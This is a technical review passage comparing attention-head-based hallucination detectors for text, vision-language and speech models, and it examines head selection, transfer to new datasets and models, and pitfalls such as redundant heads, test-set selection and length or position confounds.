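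A second method fits an L1 classifier on each of five different parts of the training data and keeps the features with non-zero coefficients in at least four of the five fits. This left 99 features: 39 audio ratios, 36 audio consistencies, 20 audio entropies and 4 text entropies. They may come from fewer than 99 heads, since one head can supply several features. The table gives Voxtral's PR-AUC.

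| Features kept | Number | VoxPopuli | CALLHOME |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four kinds, all heads | 3,840 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| All four kinds, 75 heads each | 300 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| All four kinds, 25 heads each | 100 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| L1 selection | 99 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Audio ratio, all heads | 960 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Audio ratio, selected heads | 100 | 0.64 | 0.58 |

Selection lowers performance by 0.03 on the familiar speeches and raises it by 0.09 on the phone conversations. The full detector probably overfits, since it has more than three coefficients for every hallucination in its training data.

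The last two rows suggest that the problem is too many coefficients rather than harmful heads. With the audio ratio alone, removing 860 of the 960 heads makes no difference on CALLHOME. Selection helps only when the classifier starts with four features per head.

The evidence that a hundred heads generalise better than all heads also comes from a single model, Voxtral, on one new dataset. For Qwen, keeping 75 heads per feature lowers the CALLHOME score slightly, from 0.61 to 0.59, and the paper gives no Qwen result for a set of about 100 features.

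Detectors trained on transcription failed on speech translation, scoring 0.15 for Qwen and 0.08 for Voxtral, where guessing scores 0.05. After retraining on translations, both scored 0.44, compared with 0.25 and 0.17 for the best baselines. Selecting heads made almost no difference here, since detectors using all heads scored 0.43.

However, the definition of a hallucination also changed with the task. For translation, it was any output in the bottom 5% on an automatic quality score. Some of the failure may therefore come from the labels rather than the heads.

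### Separate heads against the layer average

Wang and colleagues, from Peking University and Joy Future Academy, studied words and answers that an image doesn't support. For each token, they added up each head's attention to each of four sources: the system prompt, the image, the user's text and the model's output so far. One head's totals might be 0.60, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.20.

They call a head's average shares on faithful tokens its *faithful role*, and a departure from this average a *Role-Break*:

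deviation = (share − mean share on faithful tokens) / standard deviation on faithful tokens

The final detector converts the four shares into three log-ratios, such as attention to the image relative to attention to the prompt's text. It then applies logistic regression to the deviations of all heads.

A linear classifier does equally well with the raw shares, even though the name suggests that the departure from a role is what matters. Subtracting a constant from a feature only changes the classifier's constant term, and dividing the feature only rescales its coefficient. In the paper's tests, the two steps together changed AUROC by less than 0.001. Converting to log-ratios also made little difference.

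Keeping the heads separate mattered far more. Wang and colleagues trained one classifier on the raw shares of every head and another on the mean shares over each layer's heads. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the first uses 4,096 features and the second uses 128. POPE and AMBER contain yes/no questions about images, while M-HalDetect and COCO-Caption contain image descriptions. Each cell gives AUROC for the layer average, then for separate heads, averaged over three splits with no images shared between training and test data.

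| Model | POPE | AMBER | M-HalDetect | COCO-Caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.950 / 0.971 | 0.928 / 0.981 | 0.780 / 0.851 | 0.827 / 0.926 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.951 / 0.972 | 0.945 / 0.986 | 0.776 / 0.858 | 0.820 / 0.934 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.959 / 0.979 | 0.962 / 0.989 | 0.781 / 0.858 | 0.892 / 0.964 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.943 / 0.976 | 0.931 / 0.986 | 0.752 / 0.816 | 0.863 / 0.955 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.805 / 0.958 | 0.815 / 0.959 | 0.754 / 0.835 | 0.799 / 0.935 |
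| MiniGPT-4 | 0.798 / 0.932 | 0.791 / 0.943 | 0.773 / 0.837 | 0.835 / 0.936 |

Keeping the heads separate scores higher than averaging them in all 24 comparisons, by 0.02 to 0.15. This is much stronger evidence against averaging than any of the text studies, because only the treatment of the heads changes. Averaging still does well on yes/no questions for the first four models, scoring 0.93 to 0.96. These averages are taken within each layer, so a single average over the whole model would probably do worse.

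In an earlier experiment with LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, layer averaging reduced performance most on COCO-500, a set of captions for 500 images. The paper only plots these results, but it gives exact scores for other ways of compressing the heads. The table lists LLaVA's scores first, then Qwen's. POPE-9000 is a set of 9,000 yes/no questions about the same images.

| Input to the classifier | COCO-500 | POPE-9000 |
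|---|---|---|
| Every head's deviations | 0.913 / 0.904 | 0.967 / 0.985 |
| 32 summary numbers | 0.800 / 0.803 | 0.931 / 0.950 |
| Overall size of the deviations | 0.555 / 0.675 | 0.866 / 0.890 |

On yes/no questions, a single number measuring the overall size of the deviations separates most right answers from wrong ones. This number helps little with captions, where the detector needs data on which heads deviate and in which direction.

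The yes/no test is somewhat artificial. Wang and colleagues inserted both "Yes" and "No" after every question and measured the attention at each, so many of the wrong answers were ones the model wouldn't have given. They also applied the detector to the models' own answers and reversed those it rated wrong. This raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 86.4% to 89.3% on POPE and from 83.5% to 91.3% on AMBER, so the detector catches some of the model's own errors.

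Separate heads may lose their advantage when labels are scarce. On POPE, with LLaVA-1.5-7B, a detector that uses separate heads scores 0.936 when trained on 50 examples of each class, 0.944 with 200 and 0.956 with 500. A detector that uses the layer average scores 0.950 with the full training set of about 2,400 per class. Wang and colleagues didn't train the layer-average detector on the smaller sets, but it should need fewer labels because it has one thirty-second as many coefficients.

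They also didn't test a detector that used only selected heads. Keeping just the middle half of the layers lowered the score by at most about 0.01 on average. Many heads are therefore dispensable, but it's unclear how few would be enough.

### When more attention goes with more errors

Wang and colleagues tested whether a model that attends more to the image describes it more faithfully. They computed a separate AUROC for each head and recorded its direction. For most measures, values on hallucinated tokens were higher in some heads and lower in others. Lookback Lens likewise needed heads with coefficients of both signs. For image attention, the direction also reversed between POPE-9000 and COCO-500.

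A signal that reverses direction between datasets is worse than a weak one. Suppose a rule treats low image attention as a warning and has an AUROC of 0.70 on one dataset. If the association is equally strong but reversed on another, the rule's AUROC there is 0.30, which is worse than random. Giving each head its own coefficient doesn't help when the same head changes direction, because the coefficient learned on the first dataset has the wrong sign on the second. The high scores for separate heads all come from training and testing on the same benchmark, so they don't show how well the detector would work under such a reversal.

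The direction of the difference in attention can vary even within one dataset. Wang and colleagues sorted LLaVA's hallucinated caption words into three groups by their attention. One group had unusually high attention to the image, another had unusually low attention to the image, and the third had high attention to the model's own text. The sorting method always produces the requested number of groups, so there may not be exactly three kinds of hallucination. But a detector that flags only low image attention would miss many words in the group with high image attention.

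A model can attend strongly to the image and still answer wrongly. For example, it may attend closely to a grey rock that it mistakes for an elephant. A head's total attention to the image also doesn't show whether the head attends to the right part, and the total can rise simply because another source gets less attention. On POPE, the heads' attention to the user's text alone predicted errors slightly better than their attention to the image, with an average AUROC of 0.961 against 0.954.

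### Removing heads as a causal check

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their deviations could be a cause of hallucination, a result of it, or an attempt at correction. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Attention Imbalance Rectification*, tested causation by removing heads from LLaVA-1.5-7B one at a time. For each token in a description, they measured how much the removal lowered its probability:

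drop = probability with the head − probability without it

effect(head) = (mean drop for hallucinated tokens − mean drop for other tokens) / √(sum of the two variances)

A large positive effect means the head supports hallucinated words more than other words. The 20 heads with the largest effects gave text 5.1 times as much attention as the image. The ratio was 2.4 for the average head and 1.5 for the 20 heads with the smallest effects.

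Sun, Li and colleagues describe this last group as having little influence on hallucination. But the formula gives its lowest values to heads that support correct words more than hallucinated ones, so the group may include heads that actively keep the description faithful. That would fit the group's greater attention to the image.

They then changed the attention of the top 20 heads. When a head's attention to text passed a threshold, they multiplied its attention weights on text by 0.1 and those on the image by 3.5. The share of captions with at least one invented object fell from 51.8% to 32.1%, and the model's score on a general test of visual ability rose from 27.6 to 30.5.

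This is good evidence that attention in these heads affects hallucination, but it doesn't show that their original imbalance caused hallucination. A head with a text-to-image ratio of 5.1 gives about 0.84 of its attention to text and 0.16 to the image. The change turns these into 0.084 and 0.56, which reverses the balance instead of bringing it back to average. The paper also doesn't report making the same change in 20 random heads, so we don't know how much choosing these particular heads helped.

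Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, studied questions that falsely assume something about an image, such as the presence of an absent object. To rank the heads, they replaced each head's output with its output for a neutral question and measured how this changed the model's preference for the wrong answer. They then removed the top-ranked heads in five models. Removing heads that drove the error lowered the hallucination rate, for example from 69.0% to 42.9% in InternVL3-8B and from 28.8% to 22.5% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Removing heads that resisted the error raised the rate, while removing random heads as a control made little difference.

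Heads can therefore have opposite effects on the same failure, as the mixed signs in the detectors suggested. Jiang and colleagues also trained a probe on the average output of the resisting heads. It recognised questions with false assumptions with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.95, and using the driving heads instead worked about as well. These probes use the heads' outputs rather than their attention weights, and they detect a conflict in the input, not a wrong answer.

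Removing heads one at a time can also miss important ones, because other heads may carry the same information. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that no single head carried most of the information from the image to the text, and measured contributions by removing many heads together. The ranking by Sun, Li and colleagues could therefore have left out groups of heads that matter only in combination.

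### How far the results apply to text

The layer-average result is the most likely to hold for text-only models, because the heads belong to the same kind of language model. LLaVA-1.5-7B, for instance, started as the text-only Vicuna-7B. Sun, Li and colleagues compared the two models' attention among the output tokens and found a cosine similarity of 0.81 in the top 20 heads. Repeating Wang and colleagues' test on text would only require replacing the image with the supplied document.

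The gain from separate coefficients could be larger or smaller for documents. It could be larger because documents vary in length, whereas LLaVA-1.5 turns every image into 576 tokens, and this variation gives separate coefficients more shared noise to cancel. It could be smaller if most heads move in the same direction, as they did in AggTruth, because averaging then loses less. Captions are probably a better guide to summaries than yes/no questions are, and for the stronger models, averaging did the most damage on captions relative to the easier tasks.

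Of the speech features, the audio ratio is the easiest to use on text because it came from a text detector. Audio consistency depends on the output following the recording in order, so it might work for document translation. But a faithful summary can skip passages or return to the same sentence several times, so a high correlation between steps would be a much less reliable warning for summaries.

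## Whether the same heads work on another dataset or model

In Voxtral, about a hundred features chosen on parliamentary speeches outperformed the full set on phone conversations. A list of selected heads is worth keeping only if it regularly works on new data too. Otherwise each new dataset or model needs new labels and a new selection, and the list saves little beyond some computing time.

Researchers can check whether the same heads work elsewhere by comparing the lists of heads selected on different datasets, or by training a detector on one dataset or model and testing it on another. The second test is better, because two quite different lists can work equally well.

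### Lists from four datasets

van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, compared the lists. The detector measures how concentrated each head's attention is, regardless of which tokens receive it. A head that spreads its attention evenly over T tokens gives each of them 1/T. The feature is the KL divergence of the head's actual weights from this even spread, which simplifies to

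feature(head) = ln T − entropy of the head's weights

A head that spreads its attention evenly over 100 tokens gets 0, and a head that attends to only one of them gets 4.61. A head that puts half its attention on one token and spreads the rest evenly gets 1.61. The same pattern over 200 tokens gets 1.96, so the feature also depends on the length of the text.

van Dijk tested length separately on trivia questions answered by Llama-3.2-3B. Answer length had an AUROC of 0.36 for correct answers, so a detector that simply flags long answers would get 0.64. Length could therefore explain part of the probe's performance, though not all of it.

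The probe averages each head's feature over the answer's tokens and uses logistic regression with an L1 penalty. The table gives its AUROC on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA (trivia questions), HotpotQA and GSM8K (school maths problems).

| Dataset | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.906 | 0.906 | 0.891 |
| TriviaQA | 0.835 | 0.846 | 0.835 |
| HotpotQA | 0.804 | 0.796 | 0.778 |
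| GSM8K | 0.767 | 0.945 | 0.789 |

The two scores of 0.835 on TriviaQA may be a copying error, because their accuracies, calibration errors and standard deviations are also identical. On TruthfulQA, the models only had to pick a letter from a list of options, so the high scores there may not carry over to free text.

Each probe was trained and tested on the same dataset, and van Dijk leaves tests across datasets to future work. The paper compares the heads that the L1 penalty kept for each dataset. No head appears for all four. An appendix lists 71 heads across the three models that the probe selected repeatedly over ten random seeds. Only nine of them appear for more than one dataset, and one, in Mistral-7B, appears for three.

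This is still far more overlap than chance would produce. Comparing each model's four lists in pairs gives 11 matches in total, while random lists of the same lengths would give about one. So some heads seem useful on several datasets. But the paper doesn't mention rescaling the features, so the overlap could also arise because the L1 penalty favours heads whose values vary a lot.

The small overlap also doesn't show that a list from one dataset would fail on another. L1 keeps only some of a group of similar heads, and small differences in the data can decide which ones. An experiment with Llama-3.2-3B on TriviaQA supports this explanation. Removing the 50 heads with the largest coefficients, out of 672, changed AUROC from 0.858 to 0.872, so other heads could evidently replace the ones the probe relied on most.

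Lookback Lens provides more direct evidence, because a detector using only the 100 heads with the largest coefficients on one task kept nearly all of the full detector's AUROC on another. So a list of heads can be useful on new data even if selecting heads again on that data would produce a different list. But this doesn't make the listed heads the place in the model where errors show up.

van Dijk also found no head that the probe selected in all three model families. This result means much less, because it counts only exact matches of layer and head number. Llama-3.2-3B has 28 layers of 24 heads, while Qwen3-4B has 36 layers of 32, so layer 14 is halfway through one model and well before the middle of the other. Head numbers within a layer are arbitrary even when two models have the same shape. The appendix contains three exact matches between pairs of models, and random lists would give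 one or two. Exact matching would find little more than this even if all three models had heads that did identical jobs.

### Sink scores and depth

Depth is easier to compare than head numbers, because a layer's position can be expressed as a fraction of the model. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, examined it with a detector called SinkProbe. An *attention sink* is a token, usually the prompt's first, that attracts a lot of attention although it carries little meaning. For each head, a token's *sink score* is the average weight it receives from itself and all later tokens:

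sink score(i) = mean of weight(i, i), weight(i + 1, i), …, weight(T, i)

SinkProbe keeps the k largest sink scores in each head but does not record which tokens they belong to. The largest score almost always belongs to a token in the prompt, typically the first. Lower-ranked scores more often belong to tokens in the answer, perhaps partly because the score of a token near the end is an average over few attention weights, so a single large weight can make it high.

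With all heads, SinkProbe had the highest AUROC of seven attention-based detectors in 23 of 28 combinations of model and dataset. But its average lead over Lookback Lens was only about 0.01, and Binkowski and colleagues reported the best of nine values of k for each combination, which slightly favours SinkProbe.

They then used an L1 penalty to see which features mattered, apparently with ten sink scores per head. The classifier kept between 1% and 4% of the features:

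| Dataset | Llama-3.2-3B, of 6,720 | Mistral-Nemo, of 12,800 |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 58 | 110 |
| GSM8K | 38 | 82 |
| NQ-Open | 204 | 510 |
| UMWP | 228 | 177 |

NQ-Open contains factual questions, and UMWP contains maths problems, some of them unanswerable. They are the largest of the four datasets, with about 2,700 to 5,200 answers each, while the others have about 760 to 1,300. As in SAT Probe, a fixed L1 setting penalizes features less on larger datasets, so the number of selected features partly depends on the number of examples. The number of selected heads is also unclear, because one head can supply up to ten features.

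Binkowski and colleagues conclude that the signal is relatively localised. The small number of selected features is weak evidence for this, since L1 also drops redundant features. SHAP, another measure of feature importance, spread importance over more features, although its top features largely overlapped with those of L1.

To locate the signal by depth, they added up the absolute coefficients in each layer. Middle and final layers contributed most. van Dijk found a similar but uneven pattern when dividing each model into thirds. The table gives the share of selected heads in each third:

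| Layers | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 15.5% | 28.1% | 33.8% |
| Middle | 53.5% | 35.9% | 46.3% |
| Late | 31.0% | 35.9% | 20.0% |

A random selection would put a third of the heads in each row. Llama's heads are clearly concentrated in the middle layers, but Qwen's are only slightly so. Even for Llama, removing all the middle layers from the TriviaQA probe lowered its AUROC only from 0.858 to 0.844. A rule that keeps the middle layers, like the one in RAUQ, is therefore more likely to work on a new model than a list of head numbers, but it may leave out many useful heads.

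### LEMON: a detector that ignores head numbers

Bar-Shalom and colleagues found almost no correlation between the lookback ratios of same-numbered heads in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, and they explain why there is no reason to expect one. A layer joins the outputs of its heads end to end and multiplies the result by an output matrix. Swapping heads 3 and 7, along with the corresponding blocks of the output matrix, does not change what the layer computes. With 32 heads, there are about 2.6 × 10³⁵ equivalent orders, and nothing in training favours one over another.

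Their detector, LEMON, gives the same score for any order of the heads within a layer. Its internal steps are *equivariant*, which means that reordering their input reorders their output in the same way. The last step averages over heads and layers, so the order has no effect on the score. In the simpler of its two versions, the calculation amounts to

score = g(mean over all heads h of f(attention of head h))

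where f and g are learned functions and f is the same for every head. LEMON therefore can't learn a coefficient for head 7 of layer 12. But it also isn't equivalent to averaging the attention weights, because f comes before the mean. Suppose one pair of heads gives the context 0.9 and 0.1 of its attention, while another pair gives it 0.5 and 0.5. Both pairs average 0.5. If f squares each value, the means become 0.41 and 0.25, so LEMON can tell the pairs apart without knowing which head is which.

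The real f works on a graph instead of a single number. LEMON treats tokens as points and attention weights as links between them. It drops weights below 0.1 and merges the prompt into one point and the answer into windows of eight tokens. For each head, it then passes information along the links and across the windows. It also uses the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote.

Each layer works on the output of the one before, so layers are not interchangeable. Bar-Shalom and colleagues still treat a shift in layer numbers as an approximate symmetry, since models differ in depth. The simpler version treats a head in layer 3 exactly like one in layer 30, yet it did slightly better than the version that exchanges information between heads and layers, with an average AUROC of 0.694 against 0.678. Depth may therefore matter less than the selected heads suggest, at least for a detector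 used on an unfamiliar model.

These scores and those for Lookback Lens come from the same test, which leaves each of six models out of training in turn. The texts come from RAGTruth, and the AUROCs are computed within each of its three tasks and then averaged, so differences in hallucination rates between the tasks can't inflate them. The table compares the simpler version of LEMON with raw lookback ratios and with lookback ratios after heads are matched by their mean ratios.

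| Model left out | Token probability | Lookback ratios | Lookback ratios, matched | LEMON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.578 | 0.488 | 0.613 | 0.749 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.523 | 0.539 | 0.542 | 0.755 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.676 | 0.495 | 0.575 | 0.685 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.583 | 0.524 | 0.606 | 0.648 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.616 | 0.543 | 0.501 | 0.662 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.611 | 0.500 | 0.587 | 0.663 |

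LEMON does best on all six models, though its lead over token probability on Mistral-7B is only 0.009. Part of its advantage comes from using those probabilities more effectively, since it averages 0.645 without any attention. With attention but no probabilities, it averages 0.656, which is the fairer comparison with the 0.571 for matched lookback ratios. But LEMON is a neural network and the lookback detector is a logistic regression, so this gap doesn't come only from how they treat the order of the heads.

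A variant of LEMON isolates that effect better. It uses the same attention and probabilities but replaces the equivariant steps with ordinary network layers, which can learn different weights for different head positions. Its average AUROC is 0.587, below that of token probability alone. This is strong evidence that weights learned for particular head numbers hurt detection on a new model. Chuang and colleagues transferred a detector from a 7B to a 13B model, but first had to fit a linear map between the two models' heads.

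Each left-out model has a relative from the same developer among the five training models, which makes the test easier. Bar-Shalom and colleagues also tested the trained detectors on answers from ten other models or model versions, including ones from the Pythia and SmolLM2 families. These models answered questions without documents, so the task changed as well. LEMON averaged 0.677 and token probability averaged 0.538. Each test set had at most 100 answers, and LEMON did worse than token probability on one set, the answers from Phi-4-mini. The comparison didn't include lookback ratios.

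The hallucination tests also omitted plain head-averaged attention, which is likewise unaffected by reordering. Another experiment included it as a baseline, measuring the last token's attention to the instructions, averaged over all heads and layers. In that experiment, the detectors read a harmful request with added text meant to make the model comply, and predicted whether it would. The baseline had an average AUROC of 0.585, compared with 0.650 and 0.633 for the two versions of LEMON. On the two Qwen models, however, the baseline scored 0.676 and 0.678, and only one of LEMON's four scores was higher. So an average that needs no training can sometimes compete with LEMON when a detector has to work on a new model.

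LEMON's results are a reason not to reuse one model's list of useful head indices in another model. The new model probably has heads that behave similarly, but using them requires a mapping between the two models' heads, a new selection, or a detector that doesn't depend on head positions. A few labelled examples from the new model also help, and they raised LEMON's scores further.

### A detector trained for each model

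In *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) kept all the heads and trained a separate detector for each model. The detector is a small transformer with about 10 million parameters that runs alongside the language model. They call it an *uncertainty head*, but it is not one of the model's attention heads.

For each generated token, the uncertainty head receives the largest token probabilities and the weights that every attention head gives to a few preceding tokens, usually two to five. For Mistral-7B, two preceding tokens give 2,048 attention inputs. A small transformer combines these inputs over the whole answer and scores each factual claim.

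This design doesn't select attention heads, but it depends on their positions because each head has its own place in the input. Rearranging the heads would scramble that input, so an uncertainty head trained on Mistral can't simply be moved to Gemma. Shelmanov and colleagues could test transfer only to other topics and languages within one model.

The detectors were trained on English biographies written by the model itself. GPT-4o split each biography into claims and labelled them. The table gives PR-AUC for detecting claims that GPT-4o marked as unsupported. "Token probabilities" refers to claim conditioned probability, generally the strongest of the baselines that need no training. The second row averages the results for cities, films, inventions, books, artworks, landmarks and events.

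| Model and text | Guessing | Token probabilities | Lookback Lens | Uncertainty head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, biographies | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Mistral-7B, seven other topics | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Gemma-2-9B, English | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Gemma-2-9B, Russian | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Gemma-2-9B, Chinese | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Gemma-2-9B, German | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

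Scores on other topics are lower mainly because unsupported claims are rarer there. Relative to guessing, both trained detectors do at least as well on the new topics as on biographies. Adding training data from all the new topics except the one being tested raised the uncertainty head's score by at most 0.02. So the attention patterns that signal errors in biographies also seem to signal them in texts about cities or films.

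Lookback Lens is more informative about a fixed list of heads because it is a linear classifier with one coefficient per head. Its coefficients, fitted on English biographies, beat token probabilities on six of the seven other topics and in all three other languages. But in tests by Vazhentsev and colleagues, Lookback Lens fell well below perplexity when they trained it on other datasets. The results probably differ because their datasets involved different tasks, while in the first comparison the model always wrote a factual description and only the subject or language changed.

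The uncertainty head's lead over Lookback Lens comes from several differences. To separate them, Shelmanov and colleagues fed lookback ratios into the same small transformer. On held-out biographies, this version scored 0.609, compared with 0.642 for attention weights and token probabilities together. Lookback ratios therefore do nearly as well in the same network, and the lack of token probabilities may explain some of the remaining gap. Adding hidden states to attention weights and token probabilities lowered the score to 0.589, apparently because the detector overfitted quickly.

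They also measured how each head's attention to the preceding token correlates with hallucination. Most heads showed almost no correlation, but a small group showed a moderate positive or negative one. A short list of heads might therefore work for this feature too, but they didn't train the uncertainty head on one. Researchers also have little need to reuse another model's list, since labelling the responses to 3,300 biography prompts for one model cost only about $100.

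## Measurement problems the cases share

Labels may be easy to obtain, but it is harder to tell whether the heads a study selects are special. The same design weaknesses recur across the detectors, and some of these weaknesses can give almost any set of heads a good score.

### Heads that carry the same information

Heads in one model process the same text, so their readings tend to rise and fall together. This makes the size of a head's coefficient a poor guide to its importance. Suppose that in faithful text, head A attends more to the context by 0.5 standard deviations and head B by 0.4. Alone, they have AUROCs of 0.64 and 0.61. If ρ is the correlation between their noise, a classifier that uses both heads does best with coefficients proportional to

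A: 0.5 − 0.4ρ

B: 0.4 − 0.5ρ

When the noise in A and B is independent, their coefficients are 0.5 and 0.4. At a noise correlation of 0.7, the coefficients fall to 0.22 and 0.05, and at 0.9 B's coefficient turns negative. B is as informative as before, but a ranking by coefficient size would now put it far below A. At a correlation of 0.7, A and B together score only 0.64, the same as A alone, so quite different subsets of heads can score alike.

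*HalluTracer* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured this redundancy. It trained a separate logistic regression on each head's output at the last token of the prompt to predict whether a statement in the prompt is true. Within a layer, the predictions from two heads had a mean correlation of 0.65 to 0.75. Some correlation is inevitable, because every regression predicts the same label. The regressions used head outputs, not attention weights, so the results may not carry over exactly to attention features.

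They also computed the effective rank, roughly the number of independent signals among a layer's H heads:

effective rank = exp(−[p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_H ln p_H])

Each p is an eigenvalue of the heads' correlation matrix, divided by the number of heads, H. For 32 heads, the measure ranges from 1 if all are copies of one head to 32 if all are independent. It averaged 5.7 for Llama-2-7B and 3.7 for Llama-3.1-8B, which both have 32 heads per layer, and 3.5 for Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28.

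With so much overlap, the choice of head should hardly matter to a detector. Guo and colleagues tested this by choosing heads in each layer and averaging their predicted probabilities over all layers. They ranked the heads on training data only. Each cell gives AUROC on HaluEval2, TrueFalse and HELM, three sets of true and false statements.

| Heads used in each layer | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
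|---|---|---|---|
| Best one | 0.808 / 0.954 / 0.883 | 0.839 / 0.975 / 0.892 | 0.822 / 0.974 / 0.884 |
| Best five | 0.809 / 0.954 / 0.884 | 0.839 / 0.975 / 0.893 | 0.822 / 0.974 / 0.884 |
| Random one | 0.804 / 0.947 / 0.880 | 0.833 / 0.972 / 0.889 | 0.819 / 0.971 / 0.880 |
| Worst one | 0.787 / 0.917 / 0.870 | 0.820 / 0.962 / 0.881 | 0.811 / 0.962 / 0.879 |

Random heads score less than 0.01 below the best ones. But every row in the table combines at least 28 heads, with at least one from each layer, so the table doesn't show that a single random head would be enough. In a related test on six models, keeping only the best layer lowered performance by 0.006 to 0.052.

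Learning how much weight to give each layer didn't help either. Learned weights scored 0.001 below a plain average over layers, and up to 0.092 below it with a sixteenth of the training data. These results aren't evidence for averaging attention over heads, because each probe had already used labels to make a high score mean "false". The probes' scores therefore can't cancel each other out the way raw attention weights can when heads move in opposite directions.

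### Choosing heads on the test data

A study overstates a head selection's performance when it reports only the selection with the best test score, as AggTruth does with at least 13 versions of its selectors. If 13 equally good versions had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best score would exceed their true AUROC by about 0.033 on average. The real figure should be lower because versions tested on the same data have strongly correlated errors. With a correlation of 0.9, it would be about 0.01, which is still as large as many of the gains from selecting heads.

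*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) measured the inflation in models of brain recordings, where the choice was between layers instead of heads. In 36 comparisons, choosing the layer on separate validation data lowered the best score by 0.034 on average and by up to 0.191. In nine of them, a middle layer had seemed to beat the model's output but did worse than the output when the layer was chosen on validation data.

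Nested cross-validation avoids this problem by keeping the choice of heads away from the data that score it:

1. Split the data into five parts, with everything based on one document in the same part.
2. Set one part aside. Split the other four again, and use these inner splits to rank the heads and choose the selector, the number of heads and the penalty.
3. Retrain with those choices on all four parts and score the part set aside once.
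4. Do the same for each of the other parts and average the five scores.

With 13 settings and five inner splits, this requires training 325 small classifiers plus five final ones, which takes little compute once the features are stored. Each round can produce a different list of heads, so the average score describes the selection procedure rather than any one list. The variation between rounds is also informative. When Guo and colleagues picked the best single layer for Qwen2.5-7B on HELM, five training sets gave five different layers.

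Nested cross-validation can't show that the selected heads are better than others. A score of 0.80 from 100 selected heads is weak evidence that the selection helped if 100 random heads score 0.79. A fair baseline trains the same classifier on many random sets of equal size and reports how many do at least as well as the selected set. Neither Lookback Lens nor ReDeEP includes this baseline.

The random sets should also have the same number of heads in each layer as the selected set. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) matches its random controls in this way when it selects heads layer by layer. Without this matching, a selector could beat the random sets just by favouring the middle layers, where unselected heads did well in Lookback Lens.

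*Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) selected sets of five heads by the effect of removing them, and these sets stood out from random ones in the cases it audited. In several Llama and Mistral cases, though, the effects were not sharply confined to a few heads. Because the study measured effects on behaviour, it doesn't show that selected heads make better detectors.

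### Labels that length and position can predict

Chuang and colleagues used GPT-4o to label 1,000 news summaries for about $12, and this low cost helps explain why many studies use a model as the judge. A detector trained on the judge's labels also learns to predict its mistakes. If the judge flags long answers too often, a detector can score well by recognising length. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that answers a model judge labelled as hallucinated were consistently longer, and that length alone often matched or beat more complex detectors.

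The problem also occurs with human labels. On RAGTruth, *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) found hallucinations in 27% of the shortest fifth of Llama-2-13B's responses and 85% of the longest fifth. A long response has more chances to contain an error. If every sentence had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, 27% of 3-sentence responses and 85% of 18-sentence responses would contain an error.

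In *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of chest X-ray reports, a classifier that used only length had an AUROC of 0.843. Adding the model's confidence, the type of question and the category of case raised this to only 0.858.

Detectors that judge single words can also take a shortcut, by relying on the word's position. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies objects that models mention in image captions but that are not in the image. These objects tend to come late in a caption. The paper compares two detectors based on total attention with a baseline that uses only the object's position in the caption.

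| Model | Attention to the image | Attention to the caption so far | Position only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.814 | 0.834 | 0.832 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 0.887 | 0.891 | 0.885 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.793 | 0.771 | 0.739 |
| Average of six models | 0.813 | 0.812 | 0.797 |

To test whether the attention detectors rely on position, Chen and colleagues deleted the sentences before an object, which moved it earlier in the caption. They also tried replacing those sentences with text unrelated to the image, which removed the original content but kept the object's position roughly the same. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, position accounted for about 93% of the fall in the image-attention score and 98% of the fall in the caption-attention score. When a prompt made hallucinations occur earlier, detectors that depended on position fell to near chance.

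This affects the captioning results of Wang and colleagues, which are the best evidence for keeping heads separate. For the two LLaVA-1.5 models, their layer averages scored 0.827 and 0.820, about the same as position alone in this study (0.834 and 0.832). Their separate heads scored 0.926 and 0.934. The comparison is rough because the captions and labels differ, but it suggests that the layer averages may have measured little besides position, while separate heads captured information beyond it.

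Text detectors have the same weakness, since the lookback ratio and AggTruth's passage share both change with position in the answer.

Every study should report a baseline that uses only length and position. It can also compute AUROC among answers of similar length, as *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) did for a detector that uses internal states. The detector scored between 0.955 and 0.980 in each quarter of the length range, so differences in length can't explain most of its performance. It scored 0.865 on the longest tenth of answers, but that group had only 31 examples.

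Another check is the partial correlation between a detector's score and length, which removes the part that correctness explains. If s is the score, ℓ the length and y the correctness label,

partial r = (r(s,ℓ) − r(s,y) × r(ℓ,y)) / √[(1 − r(s,y)²)(1 − r(ℓ,y)²)]

*The First Token Knows* (2026) applied this to a confidence score. For a Llama model, the score's correlation with length shrank from −0.16 to −0.02 on PopQA, a set of factual questions. On TriviaQA it shrank only from −0.23 to −0.18, so the score still partly tracks length there.

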